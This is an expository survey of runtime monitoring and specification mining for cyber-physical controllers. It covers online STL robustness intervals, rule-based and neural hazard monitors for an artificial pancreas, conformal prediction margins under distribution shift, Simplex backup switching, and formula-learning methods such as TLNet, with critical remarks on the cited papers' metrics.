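Engineers test a controller, and sometimes prove it safe, before it goes into service. A monitor runs alongside the controller in service, using data from the actual road or patient. It has to evaluate a trace that hasn't finished yet.

### Judging an unfinished trace

The recovery rule, `G[0,3] ( gap < 5 → F[0,2] ( gap ≥ 10 ) )`, has a horizon of 5 seconds, so its robustness is known only at t = 5. Until then, a monitor can use the method of Deshmukh and colleagues to compute an interval that contains every robustness value the finished trace could still have.

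The method needs a range for each signal, such as 0 to 50 metres for the gap. It uses the actual value of each reading that has arrived and the whole range for each future reading. For a future reading, the value of "gap ≥ 10", which is gap − 10, could therefore be anything from −10 to 40. The method then applies the usual minimums and maximums to the lower ends and the upper ends separately.

On the gap trace from the first section (12, 9, 6, 4, 7, 11), the monitor has the following values after the reading at t = 3:

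| Moment that "always" checks | not (gap < 5) | F[0,2] (gap ≥ 10) | Larger of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 7 | 2 | 7 |
| t = 1 | 4 | −1 | 4 |
| t = 2 | 1 | −4 to 40 | 1 to 40 |
| t = 3 | −1 | −6 to 40 | −1 to 40 |

The "always" operator takes the minimum of the lower ends, −1, and the minimum of the upper ends, 4, so the interval is [−1, 4]. The next reading, 7 metres, fixes the value for t = 2 at 1, which shrinks the interval to [−1, 1]. At t = 5 the gap reaches 11 metres and the robustness is 1.

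*Online Causation Monitoring of Signal Temporal Logic* (2023) describes an online monitor that can return a verdict of true, false or unknown. The verdict is true once the whole interval is above zero and false once the whole interval is below zero. The verdict for the recovery rule stays unknown until the last reading. For the floor rule, `G[0,5] (gap ≥ 5)`, the interval is [−5, −1] after t = 3, so the monitor can report a violation two seconds before the recording ends.

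If the car fails to recover and the gap is 3 metres at t = 4 and 2 metres at t = 5, the interval for the recovery rule is still [−1, 1] at t = 4, and the monitor reports the violation at t = 5. But if the gap physically can't grow by more than 5 metres in a second, a gap of 3 metres at t = 4 can't reach 10 by t = 5, so a monitor that uses this limit can report the violation a second earlier.

The interval can also be wider than the range of possible values, although Deshmukh and colleagues state that it matches that range exactly. The calculation treats the parts of a formula as independent, like the simple reachability analysis in the previous section. For a future reading, "gap ≥ 25 or gap < 25" gets the interval [−25, 25], although its robustness can't be negative. The extra width can delay a verdict but never makes it wrong.

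The monitor keeps partial results for each part of the formula, so a new reading requires only a small update. Deshmukh and colleagues stopped each simulation run as soon as the verdict was certain, which saved 10% to 20% of simulation time in most of their experiments, while the monitor added less than 1%.

### Judging commands in an artificial pancreas

A monitor can avoid the wait by checking the controller's commands instead of their outcomes. *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a device that treats type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, a sensor measures the patient's blood glucose and a controller sets the rate of an insulin pump. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death within hours, and too little damages tissue. The monitor sits between the controller and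 the pump, receives only measurements and commands, and can replace a command before the pump carries it out.

The rules come from a hazard analysis. An analyst names the accidents and hazards with help from clinicians, then chooses the quantities that matter. Here these are blood glucose, the insulin still active in the body, and whether each is rising or falling. The analyst then lists every combination of context and command and marks those that could lead to a hazard. Each marked combination becomes a rule of the form "always, in this context, not this action". The first of the twelve is

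`G( glucose > target ∧ glucose rising ∧ insulin falling ∧ insulin < β₁ → ¬decrease )`

One rule forbids the controller from reducing the insulin rate when glucose is too high and rising while active insulin is low and falling. Ten more rules forbid a command, and another requires the pump to stop when glucose is very low. None of the rules contains "eventually", so the monitor can check each command as soon as the controller issues it. The choice of contexts and thresholds already includes the prediction that harm would follow.

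Clinicians can say that "little insulin" matters, but not what number counts as little for a particular patient. Zhou and colleagues therefore fitted the thresholds, such as β₁, from simulated accidents. They injected faults by zeroing, freezing or distorting values in the controller's software, ran 882 faulty simulations for each patient, and looked for thresholds that would have caught the harmful commands.

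For a condition of the form "value ≥ β", let r = value − β at a moment that led to a hazard. If r is negative, the rule misses that moment. If r is large, the threshold is loose and the rule probably forbids harmless commands too. The fitting procedure minimises the average of

`loss(r) = e^(−r) + r − 1 / (1 + e^(−2r))`

subject to r being at least 0. The loss is 1.60 at r = −1, 0.50 at r = 0, 0.38 at r = 0.5, 0.49 at r = 1 and 1.15 at r = 2. Missing a hazard by 1 therefore costs about three times as much as catching it with 1 to spare. Squared error would charge the same for both, so it can settle on a threshold that misses some hazards narrowly. The minimum is at about r = 0.5 in whatever unit the quantity has, so changing units changes how tight the rule is.

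### How well the pancreas monitor worked

Zhou and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated systems. One paired OpenAPS, an open-source controller, with the Glucosym patient simulator. The other paired a Basal-Bolus controller with the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical tests. Neither controller is a neural network. Each simulator supplied ten patient profiles, and each run simulated about 12 hours without meals or exercise.

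The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that were correct with the share of hazards the monitor caught. A perfect score is 1. An alarm counts as correct if a hazard follows within a set time.

| Monitor | OpenAPS and Glucosym | Basal-Bolus and UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| Prediction from a glucose model | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 |
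| Feedforward neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The twelve rules, thresholds not fitted | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| The twelve rules, thresholds fitted | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The abstract reports an increase in F1 of "up to 1.4 times". This figure compares the fitted rules with the guideline monitor on the second system, where F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.98, an increase of about 140%. The guideline monitor was easy to beat there because its false positive rate was 99%. The gain over the glucose model on the same system was 2.6%. On the first system, the fitted rules improved on the best competitor, the recurrent network, by about 10%.

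For three patients, Zhou and colleagues compared thresholds fitted to the patient's own data with thresholds fitted to other people's data. The share of missed hazards was at most 2% with the patient's own thresholds and between 21% and 28% with the others.

They then let four of the monitors intervene. If a monitor predicted too much insulin, the pump stopped, and if it predicted too little, the pump delivered a fixed maximum dose.

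| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted rules | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Feedforward neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| Glucose model | 4.3% | 123 |

The percentages are shares of the hazards that occurred in the same simulations without a monitor. Even the best monitor failed to prevent 46% of these hazards, although it predicted nearly all hazards, on average about two hours ahead. Zhou and colleagues say this is partly because a pump can add insulin but can't remove it. The decision tree's warnings came about 40 minutes earlier, but its many false alarms led to unnecessary interventions, some of which caused harm.

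All of this assumes the glucose readings are right. The monitor uses the same sensor as the controller, so a faulty reading can cause errors in both.

Zhou and colleagues also call the monitor transparent, in contrast to neural networks whose outputs come without explanations. They argue this because the rules are short and use quantities that clinicians know. They report no test in which clinicians or patients read the rules, predicted an alarm or decided whether to trust one. Twelve rules with thresholds fitted by an optimiser may well be easier to read than a network, but the experiments measured only prediction and prevention.

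### Neural monitors trained with the rules

The same group later used the rules to train neural monitors. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

`loss = ordinary loss + w · | network's output − rules' verdict |`

The network's output is 1 for an unsafe command and 0 for a safe one. The rules' output is 1 if the situation matches any of the twelve unsafe combinations, and w sets the weight given to the rules. The network still learns from examples, but training also penalizes it for contradicting the rules. These versions of the rules had no fitted insulin thresholds.

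| Monitor | F1, Glucosym | F1, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Feedforward network, data only | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Feedforward network, data and rules | 0.91 | 0.82 |
| Recurrent network, data only | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Recurrent network, data and rules | 0.86 | 0.90 |

On clean data, the rules helped the weaker network and hurt the stronger one. Their main benefit was on disturbed inputs, where the researchers measured the share of predictions that changed. They call this share robustness error, which is unrelated to the robustness of a formula. Training with the rules cut this error by up to 22.2% on average for random sensor noise, and by up to 54.2% for adversarial changes, which an attacker computes from the network's weights to cause the largest error. In a network trained without the rules, one barely visible change to the input switched the output from "unsafe"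 with 93% confidence to "safe" with more than 99.9%.

*Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, a longer study by Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, covers both fitted rules and knowledge-trained networks. It extends them to OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, with six rules about following distance. One rule classifies not braking as unsafe when the time gap to the car ahead is short and the distance is shrinking at an increasing rate. The study also uses data from a clinical trial with 168 patients, and reports F1 gains of up to 4.7 times over the baselines. Like the earlier 1.4, the 4.7 is a maximum over several comparisons, so it is weak evidence of the typical gain.

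*KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) goes further on prevention. It uses a network trained to predict blood glucose, with a penalty for changes that are too abrupt to be realistic. If the prediction enters a dangerous range, a planner searches for a sequence of doses that brings glucose back to the target before the predicted time of the hazard. In simulation this prevented 92.8% of hazards, compared with 50.9% for a purely rule-based method and 52.7% for a purely data-driven one. Planning the whole correction seems to matter more here than raising the alarm.

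### Checking a neural monitor against a formula

The penalty in the training loss encourages agreement with the rules but doesn't guarantee it, so the trained network needs a separate check.

One way to check a network that predicts violations is to use recorded runs. Once a trace is complete, engineers can evaluate the formula on it without any prediction. They can then compare the result with the network's earlier predictions and count correct alarms, false alarms, missed violations and correct silences. They have to decide how early an alarm can come and still count as correct. They also need enough recordings with violations, because a network that never raises an alarm makes no errors on safe runs.

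Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh also suggest using the rules to check the network's output while it runs, which they say makes the output easier to explain. But a disagreement doesn't show which of the two is wrong. On the Glucosym data, the rules alone were right 87% of the time and the rule-trained recurrent network 97%. The network was wrong in 3% of cases, so the rules can have been right when it was wrong in at most 3%. At that maximum, the network was right and the rules wrong in 13%. The rules were therefore right in at most about one disagreement in five, and always siding with them would make the monitor less accurate.

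Verification software could prove that the network follows simple rules. One of the twelve rules marks every command except "stop" as unsafe when glucose is below 70 milligrams per decilitre. The software would check that the network outputs "unsafe" for every input that matches this description. As with the control envelopes in the previous section, this needs only one pass through the network and no model of the patient.

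### Predicting robustness with a calibrated error

If a network forecasts the rest of a trace, a monitor can compute the robustness of the forecast and warn when it is too low. How low is too low depends on how wrong the forecasts tend to be. Lindemann, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification*, answer this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns past errors into a margin for the next one:

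1. Train a network to forecast signals.
2. Take a separate set of recorded runs, the calibration set. For each, compute the predicted robustness minus the actual robustness. A positive error means the forecast was too optimistic.
3. Sort the errors and pick a high one as the margin, C.
4. In service, forecast the rest of the current run, compute its robustness and subtract C.
5. Warn if the result is not positive.

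With K calibration runs and an allowed failure probability δ, C is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, in the sorted list. With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, C is the 95th smallest error. If C is 1.5 metres, subtracting it from a forecast robustness of +2.3 leaves +0.8, so the monitor gives no warning. A forecast robustness of +1 leaves −0.5, so the monitor gives a warning even though the forecast satisfies the formula.

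The reasoning behind this choice is short. Put the new run's unknown error together with the 99 known ones. If nothing distinguishes the new run from the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is among the 95 smallest is 95%. This gives the guarantee

`P( actual robustness ≥ predicted robustness − C ) ≥ 1 − δ`

It holds for any forecasting network, however poor. A bad network simply gets a large C and causes many warnings.

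Exchangeability is the assumption that shuffling the new run in among the calibration runs wouldn't change their joint probability distribution. Lindemann and colleagues make the slightly stronger assumption that all runs are independent draws from the same distribution.

The guarantee limits silent violations to 5% of all runs, not 5% of the runs that end in a violation. If only 4% of runs violate the formula, a monitor could miss every violation and still meet the guarantee. The guarantee also covers only a single forecast, made at a time fixed in advance. A monitor that makes ten forecasts during a run has a 5% allowance for each, which could add up to 50%. The 95% figure is an average over possible calibration sets. For a particular set of 200 runs, the true figure will usually be between 92% and 98%.

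Lindemann and colleagues tried the method on a simulated F-16 fighter aircraft, which had to stay at or above 750 metres for the next two seconds. With 5,680 calibration runs, the forecast was no more than C too optimistic in 96 of 100 test runs, close to the 95% guarantee. They also tried it on two neural network controllers that keep a simulated car in its lane. With 200 calibration runs each, the forecasts for both controllers met this condition in 95 of 100 test runs.

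For one of the lane controllers, "no warning implies no violation" reportedly held in 99 of 100 runs. But any run with a warning satisfies this property, whether or not a violation occurs, so a monitor that warned in every run would satisfy it in all 100.

A second version puts a margin around every future state instead of around the final robustness, then computes the worst robustness within those margins. It can show which part of the formula is at risk, but it needs far more data because it has to divide δ among all future steps. With 200 steps and δ = 0.05, it needs at least 3,999 calibration runs to get a finite margin, compared with 19 for the direct version.

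### When the environment changes

If engineers calibrate the monitor on dry roads and the road is now wet, cars take longer to stop and the forecasts are too optimistic more often. C, the number the monitor subtracts, is then too small. The 95% guarantee no longer holds, and nothing in the calculation reveals this. Retraining the controller can have the same effect, and so can the monitor's warnings if they trigger braking that was absent from the calibration runs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* that real-world conditions frequently violate the assumption. Researchers have proposed three kinds of repair.

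The first is a larger margin. *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (2025) keeps Lindemann and colleagues' error score but lets the runs in service come from a shifted distribution. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes the general idea of assuming a limit on how far the distribution has moved and enlarging the margin to match. If the worst robustness within the margin is negative, a safety override takes over. For example, suppose no event is more than 3 percentage points likelier in service than in calibration. Calibrating for a 2% failure rate then keeps the rate in service at 5% or below. If the limit is 5 points or more, no finite margin can guarantee that 5% rate. The limit has to come from another source, because the calibration data can't show how different future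 road conditions will be.

Another repair is to reweight the calibration runs, as Wang and colleagues do when they infer formulas from data. If wet roads make up 10% of the calibration runs but 50% of current driving, each wet run counts five times and each dry run about 0.56 times. This works if only the mix of conditions has changed and the engineers can estimate the new mix. It can't help if the calibration set contains no wet runs.

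The third repair adjusts the margin during operation. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a controller that switches to a safer policy when a learned safety estimate falls below a threshold, and adjusts that threshold based on recent errors. This method doesn't require a stable environment, but its guarantee covers only the average error rate over a long run. An average of 5% over 1,000 steps could include 50 errors in a row, or five seconds of unreliable bounds at ten steps a second.

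### Missed alarms and false alarms

A missed alarm lets the hazard happen. Each false alarm does less harm, but there can be many more of them. A false alarm interrupts a person needlessly and may make them less attentive to the next one. It makes an automatic system intervene needlessly, and such interventions caused 227 new hazards in the pancreas simulations.

The share of alarms that are false depends on how rare hazards are. In tests on the Glucosym simulator, the 2021 pancreas monitor detected over 99% of hazards and raised a false alarm in about 12% of safe runs, counting each run as a whole. About a third of the runs were hazardous, because the researchers had injected a fault into every run. At those rates, roughly four in five alarms are correct. If only one night in a hundred were hazardous and the monitor's detection and false alarm rates stayed the same, 10,000 nights would produce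 about 99 correct alarms and 1,188 false ones, so only about one alarm in thirteen would be correct.

The conformal guarantee limits only missed alarms. Lowering δ from 5% to 1% raises C and therefore the number of warnings, which the theorem does not limit. Whether a lower δ is worthwhile depends on how much harm missed alarms and false alarms each do. Zhou and colleagues (2021) combined both in a risk score that adds the patient's danger in missed hazards to the danger in hazards that false alarms caused. The fitted rules scored 0.02, the glucose model 0.22, the feedforward network 0.68 and the decision tree 0.76.

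Adjusting a monitor's threshold doesn't help it catch a hazard that the formula doesn't mention. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, calls this an inherent problem of monitors and argues that a monitor should be able to adapt when people inspect a failure and change the specification.

### Switching to a backup controller

An alarm is useful only if something can still be done. The Simplex architecture meets this condition by pairing an unverified controller, which may be a neural network, with a simpler backup that engineers have proved safe. The proof yields a recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup is guaranteed to satisfy the formula. A switch lets the unverified controller control the system as long as the system stays inside that region.

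Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues, in *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, extended this from "never enter a bad state" to rules with deadlines, including rules of the same form as the recovery rule. If the gap is 4 metres, the backup may be able to restore 10 metres in time with two seconds left, but it can't with half a second left. The recoverable region therefore has to account for the time remaining as well as the gap and the speeds.

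Before each command takes effect, the switch computes which states the system could be in one control cycle later. If all of them are in the region, the switch allows the command. If not, the software immediately tries to prove that the backup could also recover from the states outside the region. If the proof succeeds, the software adds those states to the region and allows the command. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

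These extra proofs make unnecessary takeovers, which reduce performance, less frequent. The initial region is usually too small because reachability analysis over-approximates. Maderbacher and colleagues tested the design on a simulated racing car that had to leave the kerb within 2 time units of touching it. Computing the initial region took about 20 minutes, an extra proof took less than a second, and the basic check took about 10 milliseconds. The first lap needed the most extra proofs, and the number then settled at around 40 a lap.

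The software can try to prove a larger neighbourhood around each new state, which reduces the number of proofs needed later, but these larger proofs fail more often. Between the smallest and largest neighbourhoods tested, the number of times the software extended the region fell from 2,945 to 803, while the number of times the backup took over rose from 123 to 268.

Unlike the conformal guarantee, this one allows no failures and has no time limit. It depends on the model of the plant rather than on the unverified controller. The model car could change its speed instantly, which no real car can do, so the region it produced would be too large for a real track. The backup also needs a safe action in every situation. On the race track it steered to the middle and stopped, which would be dangerous on a motorway.

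## Deriving a formula that summarises a controller's behaviour

So far the formula has come first, and engineers have tested, proved or monitored the controller against it. Specification mining works the other way round: software starts from recorded traces and infers a formula that fits them. If the traces come from a neural network controller, the formula is a candidate summary of what the controller does over many runs. (Explaining one particular command is a different task.)

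### Choices before the search

A miner can work from positive traces alone, which are recordings of the behaviour to be described. Many loose formulas are true of these traces, such as "the gap is at least 0 metres", so the miner searches for the tightest formula of a given form. It can also use both positive and negative traces, and search for a formula that is true of the positive ones and false of the negative ones. That formula describes the difference between the two classes, and it can change with different negative traces.

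Another choice is how much of the formula to fix in advance. With a template such as `G[0,5] (gap ≥ p)`, the software only has to find p. Without a template, it also searches for the formula's structure and can return a useless answer. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, point out that in a logic without explicit time limits, a formula that lists the positive traces one by one, joined by "or", always separates two classes with no trace in common. Such a formula doesn't help classify new traces. Mining methods guard against this by preferring short formulas or limiting their size.

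### Fitting, enumerating and growing trees

The simplest method is to choose parameter values for a template formula, as in parametric STL. When the traces fall into two classes, the software looks for values that separate the classes rather than the tightest values. If the lowest gap is at least 6 metres in every positive trace and at most 4 metres in every negative one, the template "the gap is always at least p metres" separates them for any p above 4 and up to 6. This method can only find patterns that the template's author thought of.

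Enumeration drops the template and tries formulas in order of size. Roy, Pote and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, describe a version for LTL:

1. List the yes-or-no facts and their negations. These are the formulas of size 1.
2. Build larger formulas by adding an operator to smaller ones.
3. Skip duplicates, such as "eventually eventually p", which means the same as "eventually p".
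4. Test each new formula on the examples, and stop when one fits.

The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with their size, so Roy and colleagues also limit how deeply temporal operators can nest. In STL, a threshold can be any real number, so the software has to either choose thresholds from a grid of values or fit them separately for each formula structure.

Ho and colleagues extend mining without templates to explicit time limits. Their software looks for pairs of traces with the same events in the same order but different delays, and finds a whole number between the two delays. It adds a yes-or-no fact for whether the delay is within that many time units, then passes everything to an ordinary LTL miner.

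In one example, an event occurs three times. The waits before the three events are 1.5, 2.6 and 1.5 time units in the positive trace. They are 1.2, 2.6 and 1.5 in one negative trace, and 1.5, 2.6 and 1.2 in the other. The positive trace takes 4.1 units over its first two waits and 4.1 over its last two, while each negative trace takes only 3.8 over one of those pairs. With P[0,4] for "at some event in the past 4 time units" and p for the event, the software returns

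`F ¬ P[0,4] P[0,4] ¬p`

The formula means that, from some event, two backward hops of at most 4 time units each can't reach the start of the trace. It is short and correct, but it takes some thought to see that it requires both pairs of waits to exceed 4.

A decision tree builds a formula from simple tests:

1. For each simple formula on a short list, find the threshold that best separates the classes.
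2. Put the best test at the root, and divide the traces into those that satisfy it and those that don't.
3. Repeat on any group that still contains both classes.
4. Read the tree as one formula. Tests along a path join with "and", and the paths that end in a positive group join with "or".

### A small set of traces, split two ways

Suppose a cruise controller produced three positive traces and a faulty version produced three negative ones, with one reading a second:

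| Trace | Class | Gap from t = 0 to t = 3 | Lowest gap | Highest gap at t = 2 or 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | positive | 12, 8, 4, 11 | 4 | 11 |
| 2 | positive | 6, 6, 7, 6 | 6 | 7 |
| 3 | positive | 14, 10, 8, 9 | 8 | 9 |
| 4 | negative | 12, 8, 4, 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | negative | 10, 4, 3, 7 | 3 | 7 |
| 6 | negative | 11, 8, 5, 6 | 5 | 6 |

The list has two simple formulas, `G[0,3] (gap ≥ c)`, which depends only on the lowest gap, and `F[2,3] (gap ≥ c)`, which depends on the last column. Neither separates the classes for any c.

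The software might start with `G[0,3] (gap ≥ 4)`. Traces 1, 2, 3 and 6 satisfy it, so only trace 6 is on the wrong side. Within that group, `F[2,3] (gap ≥ 7)` is true of traces 1, 2 and 3 and false of trace 6. The finished tree reads

`G[0,3] (gap ≥ 4) ∧ F[2,3] (gap ≥ 7)`

But `G[0,3] (gap ≥ 6)` is just as good a first split. Traces 2 and 3 satisfy it, so only trace 1 is on the wrong side. Among the other four traces, `F[2,3] (gap ≥ 8)` picks out trace 1, and the tree reads

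`G[0,3] (gap ≥ 6) ∨ F[2,3] (gap ≥ 8)`

Both formulas fit all six traces and have the same length. The first requires the gap to stay at or above 4 metres and to be at least 7 metres at some point near the end. The second requires a gap of at least 8 metres at some point near the end if the gap ever falls below 6 metres. A run with gaps of 9, 3, 2 and 12 metres violates the first formula but satisfies the second. Nothing in the six traces favours either formula, so the explanation the engineer gets depends on how the software breaks the tie.

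### Letting a neural network do the search

TLINet searches for a formula by training a network whose parts correspond to parts of the formula. As *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026) describes it, predicate modules compute the robustness of inequalities with trainable parameters. Temporal modules learn the start and end of a time interval and select "always" or "eventually". Boolean modules select which parts to include and whether to join them with "and" or "or".

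Training makes small adjustments, but "always" can't change gradually into "eventually". TLINet therefore makes each such choice at random and trains the probability, which can move gradually from 50% towards 0% or 100%. It also smooths the sharp ends of the time interval. The network outputs the robustness of the whole formula, which training raises for positive traces and lowers for negative ones. Every trained parameter corresponds to part of the formula, so the formula can be read directly from the trained network.

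### Weighted STL and TLNet

*Specifying User Preferences Using Weighted Signal Temporal Logic* (Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta, 2021) introduced weighted STL (wSTL), which attaches importance weights to the parts of a formula. The weights change the formula's robustness but not whether it is true.

TLNet, which is a different system from TLINet despite the name, uses wSTL to describe a robot's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, fix the overall shape of the formula:

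`0.5 F[ … ] ∧ 0.5 G[ … ]`

The F part is meant to capture the robot's task and the G part its constraints. Both cover the whole run. Inside each bracket, "or" joins predicates into groups and "and" joins the groups. The user supplies the predicates with their thresholds, and training sets only the weights. Eight predicates and their negations give 256 weights.

To let every part of the formula affect training, TLNet replaces the minimum in "and" and "always" with a weighted average that leans towards the low values:

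`Σ wᵢ·rᵢ·e^(−rᵢ/σ) / Σ wᵢ·e^(−rᵢ/σ)`

Here rᵢ is the robustness of one part or one moment, wᵢ is its weight, and σ is 0.5 in the experiments. For "or" and "eventually", the exponent is positive, so higher values count more in the average.

TLNet's average can be positive when the formula is false, as can the averages used in falsification. For example, if "always" covers ten equally weighted moments, nine with the value 0.8 and one with −0.2, TLNet's average is +0.35.

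A full set of 256 weights would be unreadable, so TLNet simplifies the formula in three steps.

A filter first removes predicates that hold about as often in both classes. For each predicate, it computes the shares of runs in which the predicate is always, sometimes and never true. It drops the predicate if the two classes' shares have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions. If the robot touches an obstacle at some point in 2% of the policy's runs and 5% of the random ones, the similarity is 0.9995, so the filter drops "touches the obstacle", even though avoiding the obstacle may be a vital constraint.

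Regularisation adds two penalties to the training loss. One grows when the F and G parts use the same predicate or its negation, and the other grows when two "or" groups within a part share a predicate.

Pruning then removes the smallest remaining weight, rescales the others and trains again. This repeats for 20 to 34 rounds, depending on the environment, or until either part has only one weight left.

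### The TLNet experiments

Yuasa and colleagues tested TLNet on seven policies in three simulated environments. Five of the policies control a blue agent that plays capture-the-flag on a grid against a scripted red agent. In Fetch Push, a robot arm pushes a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle. In the navigation task, a robot has to reach a goal while another object chases it.

For each policy, they recorded 500 traces of the policy and 500 of a robot moving at random. They used 80% of the traces for training and the rest for evaluation, then ran TLNet ten times with different random starting weights. The table shows the most frequent formula for each policy.

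| Policy | F part (task) | G part (constraint) | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | blue at red flag | 0.30 blue at red flag ∨ 0.70 red not at blue flag | 60% |
| Capture 0 | blue at red flag | 0.31 blue at red flag ∨ 0.69 red not at blue flag | 80% |
| Mix | blue at red flag | 0.44 blue at red flag ∨ 0.56 red not at blue flag | 60% |
| Fight | blue at red flag | 0.33 blue at red flag ∨ 0.67 blue not near red | 70% |
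| Patrol | blue at red flag | 0.52 blue at red flag ∨ 0.48 red not in blue territory | 70% |
| Fetch Push | block at target | 0.41 grip at block ∨ 0.59 block at target | 100% |
| Navigation | robot at goal | robot not near chaser | 70% |

The Fetch Push constraint is false on the policy's own runs. It requires that at every moment the grip is at the block or the block is at the target. Neither is true when a run starts, so an ordinary STL monitor would report a violation immediately. The formula still separated the two classes with 99% accuracy. In the first version of the paper (2025), Yuasa and colleagues trace this to the smoothed average, which gives too little weight to a short violation at the start. The formula also lacks the rule about not touching the obstacle, probably because the grip seldom touched it in either class.

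Yuasa and colleagues compared TLNet with two other ways of simplifying the same network. Greedy pruning removes individual weights that don't affect accuracy, and top-k pruning keeps only the three or five largest weights. They scored the formulas on three new metrics as well as accuracy:

- Conciseness is 1 divided by the number of predicates in a part.
- Consistency is the share of the ten runs that gave the most common version of a part, divided by the number of different versions. It ignores the weights.
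- Strictness is 1 / (P − C + D), where P is the number of available predicates, C the number of "ands" in the part and D the number of "ors".

Each score is an average over the F and G parts, and a missing part counts as 0. These are the averages over the seven policies:

| Method | Conciseness | Consistency | Strictness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLNet | 0.41 | 0.58 | 0.11 | 95% |
| Greedy pruning | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 94% |
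| Top-3 pruning | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 94% |
| Top-5 pruning | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 94% |

Pruning contributes the most. Without it, accuracy on the Capture policy falls from 95% to 78% and conciseness from 0.41 to 0.15. Without the filter, consistency falls from 0.33 to 0.17, and without the two penalties it falls to 0.23.

Much of TLNet's lead over top-k pruning in consistency comes from the scoring rule for missing parts. On the navigation task, top-3 pruning gave "eventually at the goal" in all ten runs but scored 0.50 because the formula had no G part. TLNet scored 0.68, although its most frequent formula appeared in only seven runs. Leaving out the chaser is a defect in a summary of this robot, but it doesn't make the results inconsistent.

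The published conciseness scores also don't match the definition. All ten Fetch Push runs gave one predicate in the F part and two in the G part, which should score (1 + 1/2) / 2 = 0.75. The paper reports 0.42, which is (1/2 + 1/3) / 2, so the program apparently counted one extra item in each part. With the correct count, TLNet's conciseness on this task is 1.5 times that of top-3 pruning instead of 1.7 times.

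The three metrics count symbols and compare runs, and the Fetch Push formula does well on all of them. None of them measures human understanding, and Yuasa and colleagues leave user studies to future work.

### What separation from random motion explains

A robot that moves at random seldom captures a flag, so "eventually at the red flag" is almost enough to distinguish a trained policy from a random one. On the Fight policy, top-3 pruning returned only that clause, which matched the 94% accuracy of TLNet's full formula. On the Patrol policy, pruning returned "eventually the red agent is eliminated", which was also 94% accurate, compared with 95% for TLNet. These accuracy results therefore give hardly any support to the constraint half of TLNet's formulas.

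Nor does it show what distinguishes a policy from another that also wins. That would require negative traces from the other policy. Yuasa and colleagues tried one alternative to random motion, a robot that always takes the action its policy rates least likely. The results barely changed, which is unsurprising because that robot isn't competent either.

The formulas for Capture and Capture 0 are a good test case. Both policies trained against a red agent that heads for the blue flag, but blue earned 0.5 for eliminating red in Capture and nothing in Capture 0. The two formulas are nearly identical, which Yuasa and colleagues count as a success. They argue that blue has to stop such an opponent to win, whether or not it is rewarded for eliminating red, so the two policies should behave alike.

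That may be right, but the formulas could also match because TLNet misses a difference between the policies. Both policies differ from a random walk in the same obvious way. The formulas contain no counts or time limits, so eliminating red much earlier in one scenario would not change them. Pruning also discards most predicates, and neither formula contains "red agent eliminated", although it was available. Yuasa and colleagues could check by reporting how often and how early each policy eliminates red, or by training TLNet to separate the two policies' traces.

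They also suggest that the policy for Mix is more aggressive than the one for Capture, because its constraint gives more weight to reaching the red flag (0.44 against 0.30). In the 2025 version, a scenario called "roomba" has the same conciseness, consistency and accuracy scores as Mix but weights of 0.35 and 0.65, much closer to Capture's. If it is the same scenario under another name, the weights are too unstable to support that interpretation. Neither version reports how much the weights vary between runs.

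### Asking about the traces on which formulas disagree

The two formulas for the six gap traces disagree about the run with gaps of 9, 3, 2 and 12 metres, so one way to choose between them is to ask someone whether that run is acceptable. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have built an algorithm on this idea:

1. A person labels a few traces as acceptable or unacceptable.
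2. The software lists every formula up to a certain size that fits the labels, and takes a smallest one as its current guess.
3. It picks a rival from the list and constructs a trace on which the guess and the rival disagree. If there is no such trace, the two mean the same thing and the rival drops out.
4. The person labels the new trace, and every formula that got it wrong drops out. If the guess was wrong, the rival takes its place.
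5. The search ends when no rival is left, and then moves on to larger formulas if the user has allowed them.

In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. At one point, the software's guess required only that a delivery eventually follow every pickup. The software asked the user about the sequence pickup, pickup, delivery, which this guess allowed. The user rejected the sequence, and that eliminated the guess. The search took 16 labels with a hint in plain English and 20 without one.

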